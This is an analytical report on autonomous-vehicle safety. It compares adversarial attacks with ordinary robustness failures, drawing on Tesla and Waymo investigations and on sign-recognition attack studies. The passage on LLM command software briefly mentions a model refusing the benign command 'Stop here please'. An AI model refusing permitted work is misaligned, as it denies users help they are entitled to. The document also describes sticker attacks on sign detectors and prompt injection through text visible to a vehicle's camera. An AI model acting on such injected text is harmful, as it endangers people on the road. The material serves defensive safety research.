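But the possibility of a new attack alone doesn't justify any particular level of spending, since the same argument would apply to almost any threat. Attackers still need a motive, and they have easier methods available. A car maker can also respond once an attack appears. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who can wait for the attacker to act first has a large advantage, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train the model on them. A car maker might reasonably spend most of its budget on glare and keep a smaller team ready for attacks.

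That plan works only if the manufacturer notices an attack quickly and can retrain, revalidate and update the detector soon afterwards. Noticing the attack may be the hardest part, because a car braking for a printed pattern looks much like one braking for a shadow until someone examines the images.

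## Whether evidence from fielded systems supports the practitioners' order

US investigations and recalls up to November 2026 support putting robustness near the top of the list. They concern cars that kept driving when glare or dust had impaired their cameras, passed stopped school buses or entered closed freeway lanes. None of the official accounts described here attributes these failures to an attack. Researchers have also tried attacks on the sign recognition of four commercial cars. Of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car they tested, two worked every time and the other 28 never worked.

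### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains responsible. It relies on cameras alone to perceive the road, after Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. Tesla also added software that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This software is a runtime monitor of the kind that automotive engineers said in interviews was hard to specify.

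The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage in March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. In several, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the fatal crash killed a pedestrian and that the second stage covers about 3.2 million cars.

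In these crashes, the cameras' view was degraded, which is a robustness problem, and the monitor did not detect this in time, which an engineer could equally call a systems engineering problem. NHTSA's opening document of the same title (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure of "system engineering controls". The agency now defines it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, so the investigation concentrates on the monitor.

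Tesla has improved the monitor, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is also looking into the removal of radar. In a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, the agency asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and for the distances at which FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and direct sun. NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented the crashes.

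According to the letter, the drivers also may not have known that they needed to intervene, which matters because safety ratings often rely on the driver as a backup. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a worked example from the chip maker Qualcomm. A car offers hands-off driving only on suitable roads, and a learned perception component classifies whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly classifies the road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering.

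Because the driver is still responsible for control, the engineers gave this hazard the lowest rating under ISO 26262, "quality management", which triggers none of the special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, they found that the same event could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment. It can happen without a component failure or an attack on the car. The example is hypothetical, but a team that stopped after the ISO 26262 analysis could miss the hazard altogether.

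### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. In November 2026, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice on the same day (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). NHTSA is also examining an earlier recall concerning school buses.

| Problem | What happened | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Vehicles entered closed lanes and continued driving, in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November | No collisions or injuries |
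| Police hand signals | A vehicle stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic and moved off | One collision, on 8 May |
| Stopped school buses | Vehicles slowed or stopped, then passed buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms | 19 violations recorded in Austin and six in Atlanta |

The incident count and the account of the collision come from the car news site AutoSpies, which summarized the filings in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline and quotes Waymo's claim that its vehicles cause far fewer injuries than human drivers.

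These descriptions cover what the vehicles did, so they don't show whether a learned component or conventional planning software was at fault. They are also hard to match to the seven challenges from 2017. The vehicle at the intersection apparently recognised the officer, since it stopped, but it lacked a rule, learned or written, that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. An engineer could attribute that failure to the requirements, the tests, or the huge number of situations a car can meet. It would count as a "robustness" problem only in the broadest sense of the word.

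The records also bear on whether a manufacturer can wait for an attack and then respond. Waymo began sending out its fix for hand signals in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. Tesla started work on its improved monitor seven months after the fatal crash. The school bus fix may not have worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said every vehicle had received the fix. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March 2026.

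A company that operates its own fleet can respond faster by suspending service. Waymo suspended all freeway trips in the US within days of a California ban, before it had a remedy. It could do the same if someone found a pattern that reliably stopped its cars on freeways.

### Counts without rates

None of these records gives a failure rate, because that requires knowing how many miles the cars drove in the conditions concerned. Nine crashes would be nine per million miles if cars using FSD drove one million miles in glare, fog and dust, but 0.09 per million if they drove 100 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage from July 2024 onward, divided by driving mode and vehicle model. That would show how far the cars drove with FSD engaged, but not how much of that distance was in poor visibility. It also would not cover the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023.

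The counts are uncertain too. NHTSA believes limits in how Tesla stored and labelled its data could have led to under-reporting. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* reports that in January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand for a separate investigation into traffic violations. It was checking about 300 a day, by hand because its keyword searches also returned many events that were not violations.

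A record that a system was switched on does not show that it caused the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deaths in federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. Some official entries are only allegations. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about roughly 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. The petition lists four incidents and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

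Total harm matters more than the rate, though, for deciding what to work on first. Poor visibility was associated with at least nine crashes and a death, and that minimum doesn't depend on the mileage. Engineers need the rate for other purposes, such as checking whether an update helped or comparing the system with human drivers.

Attacks could have happened without appearing in these records. Investigators looking for defects may record an attack as a false alarm. In the low-visibility investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla for video of every crash, which might show a pattern an attacker had placed near the road. But the agency selected those crashes because visibility was poor, so they are a poor sample for finding attacks.

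### Altered signs and four commercial cars

Claims that altered signs could fool a real car go back to at least 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported consistent success against one commercial system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested whether such results hold for other cars.

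The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both. The team reproduced three published attacks that place stickers on a sign to hide it from the detector. It had no access to the cars' software, so it prepared each attack on two publicly available detectors, which gave six versions. The team tested each version against each of the five car functions, for a total of 30 combinations, and drove three times for each combination.

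| Function tested | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 |

The attacks succeeded 6.7 percent of the time overall. In the papers that introduced them, stickers prepared on one detector fooled another 51.6 percent of the time on average. But the two attacks that fooled Car 2 worked in all three runs, even though both had worked less than half the time in the original papers against detectors they weren't prepared on. An attacker who happened to choose that car would have succeeded more often than the published results would suggest. The researchers reported the problem to the manufacturer.

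With only three runs per test, some of the zeros could come from attacks that work fairly often. An attack that succeeds 60 percent of the time would still fail all three runs in about 6 of every 100 tests. The team also drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed and under 5 seconds at 25 mph, so the slow tests gave the cars far more chances to detect the sign.

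The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of US cars sold in 2023 that have sign recognition. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Why laboratory success did not carry over

One likely reason is that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. When the researchers then hid the sign for a minute, the cars still reacted to it as they drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it.

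If the car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign and the attack defeats each one with probability *q*, the sign stays hidden with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* at 90 percent and ten chances, that probability is 35 percent. Successive camera images are not independent, so the real figure would differ. But Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less once they took memory into account.

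Sign memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed. All six attacks failed on Car 1, which had no such memory, and the researchers fooled only Car 2, which had it. Differences between the commercial detectors and the public ones used to prepare the stickers probably also matter.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, because the car has to detect it only once. A false sign with a 10 percent chance of being detected on each of ten tries would register 65 percent of the time. The tests on commercial cars covered only attacks that hide real signs. They are weak evidence about the printed pattern that makes an animal-detection camera trigger braking, because that pattern is closer to a false sign.

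Waymo's collision at the intersection reflects the same design problem in ordinary driving. A car that retained the officer's signal the way these cars retain signs would have stayed where it was. Retaining a signal is harder than retaining a stop sign, which applies until the car passes it, because an officer can change the instruction at any moment. Better memory would protect against crossing traffic and some attacks, so a team could justify the work without assuming an attacker.

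### Whether a fooled detector changes what the car does

The tests on commercial cars measured whether the sign appeared on the dashboard. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the ICCV computer vision conference, examines whether the car then drives through the junction. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent.

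The team printed altered stop signs, filmed them from a moving viewpoint between 45 and 4 metres away, and measured how often four public detectors recognised them at each distance. They then ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and made it miss the sign as often as the detectors had. Five pairings of a published attack with a detector succeeded about 45 percent of the time on average when judged by the detector alone. None made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

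The attacks worked best at long distances, where missing the sign mattered least. The simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. Under one of the attacks, the detector still recognised the sign in 90 percent of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away, so the car had detected it before it had to brake.

That result depends on how hard the car brakes. With gentler braking at 35 mph, one of the same published attacks made the car run the sign in 20 percent of trials with one setting of the tracking software and 50 percent with another.

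The team then redesigned the attacks around the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The car crossed the line in about 70 percent of runs on average, up from zero, with rates ranging from 10 to 100 percent depending on the detector and the speed. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because they aimed at the wrong target, which later attackers could correct.

The results also point to ordinary failures. The researchers excluded cases in which the car sometimes ran an unaltered stop sign, and three of the nine combinations of detector and speed are missing from the results for the redesigned attacks. Another table in the paper shows no violations with unaltered signs at any speed, which is not quite consistent with those exclusions. But the oldest detector never recognised a normal sign from more than 20 metres, about the distance the car needed to stop from 35 mph, so a car with that detector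 could run a stop sign at that speed without any attack.

The most worrying result involved pedestrians. The team simulated a person wearing a T-shirt with a published pattern that hides people from detectors. The car already hit the pedestrian in about 47 percent of runs before the redesign, and in about 82 percent after it. The comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused. The simulated car also relied only on camera detections, and a production car with radar or laser sensors might still have stopped.

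### Language models that take commands

Car makers and researchers are now trying large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in vehicles. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examined what this means for safety. They tested Talk2Drive, open-source research software that transcribes a driver's spoken command and uses a language model to turn it into a script that controls the car.

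They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. The last column below shows how far a car travels at 30 mph in the average time.

| Model | Average time from speech to action | Longest time | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 25 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 41 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 49 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s | 235 m |

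Newer or smaller models may be faster, but there were problems besides delay. When a driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. In another run, the speech recognition transcribed an English sentence about parking as Welsh, and the model issued a command anyway. When an instruction to slow down and move right reached Claude Opus 4.5 as an empty transcript, the model chose to move left.

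The four models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57 to 70 percent of commands, but the researchers warn against treating this agreement as accuracy. For example, the rule and all four models chose a lane change to the left in response to "Please speed up". The test was also too small to show how often such failures would occur on the road, and the researchers present it only as proof that they can occur.

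These failures belong to robustness, requirements and integration, and none required an attack. They also show a difficulty that the 2017 questionnaire did not cover. A car maker that buys a general-purpose model has no control over its training and little access to its workings. Often it can only give the model plain-language instructions and monitor the result. Under ISO/PAS 8800, AI systems should behave as people intend, but Feakins and colleagues find that the standard covers this in only a few short sections.

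### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

Language models also give attackers a new route, known as prompt injection. A model receives its instructions as text and may not reliably separate them from other text in its input. A vision-language model also accepts images, so its input can include the words on a poster or a parcel. If such a model helps to steer a car or a warehouse robot, text in view of the camera could in principle influence what the machine does. Feakins and colleagues name prompt injection among the risks that future work must address, but they did not test it.

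This could weaken the argument that attackers have easier methods than fooling a model. An attacker needs no expertise to write a sentence, and can use it to request a particular action. How much this matters depends on what the model controls. A misleading poster is only a nuisance if the model just chooses music or explains the route. But if the model can order a lane change, the car needs a conventional function that blocks unsafe ones, and that function would also have blocked the wrong lane change after the empty transcript.

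Prompt injection differs from an ordinary break-in because it works by misleading the model. In Talk2Drive, the model selects a script that moves the car. Someone who gains access to the car's computer can replace that script without misleading the model, so a model that resists every misleading sentence would offer no protection. In a factory, an intruder who can send commands directly to a valve can likewise bypass the AI system that advises the operator. Conventional security can stop these break-ins, but it can't stop a prompt injection delivered by text on a poster.

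A report that hackers had stopped a fleet of robotaxis would be evidence that attacks on machine learning deserve more attention only if the hackers had fooled a model, rather than, for example, stolen a password.

### Evidence that would move attacks up the list

The most direct evidence would be a crash in which investigators found an altered object, showed that it caused the error, and repeated the error with the same software. The investigations and recalls described above contain no such case, but they cover two American companies and were not searches for attackers, so they do not rule one out. The respondents who reported dangerous vehicle errors to Grosse and colleagues doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

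A record of attempted attacks would also help, even if the attacks failed. Manufacturers could search their video for printed patterns near the road and publish how many they found per million miles. Any comparison with glare lacks this count. A low count would be reassuring only for now, since attackers adapt.

Two attacks reliably hid a stop sign from one popular car, and simulations suggest that attacks designed for the whole vehicle can work much better than those in earlier research. The maker of that car has good reason to act, and other makers have good reason to test their own cars. The industry as a whole would have reason to rank attacks higher if the same attack worked on several makes at normal road speeds and changed how the cars drove. False signs should be among the first things to test, because the memory that protects cars against hidden signs makes them more vulnerable to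 false ones.
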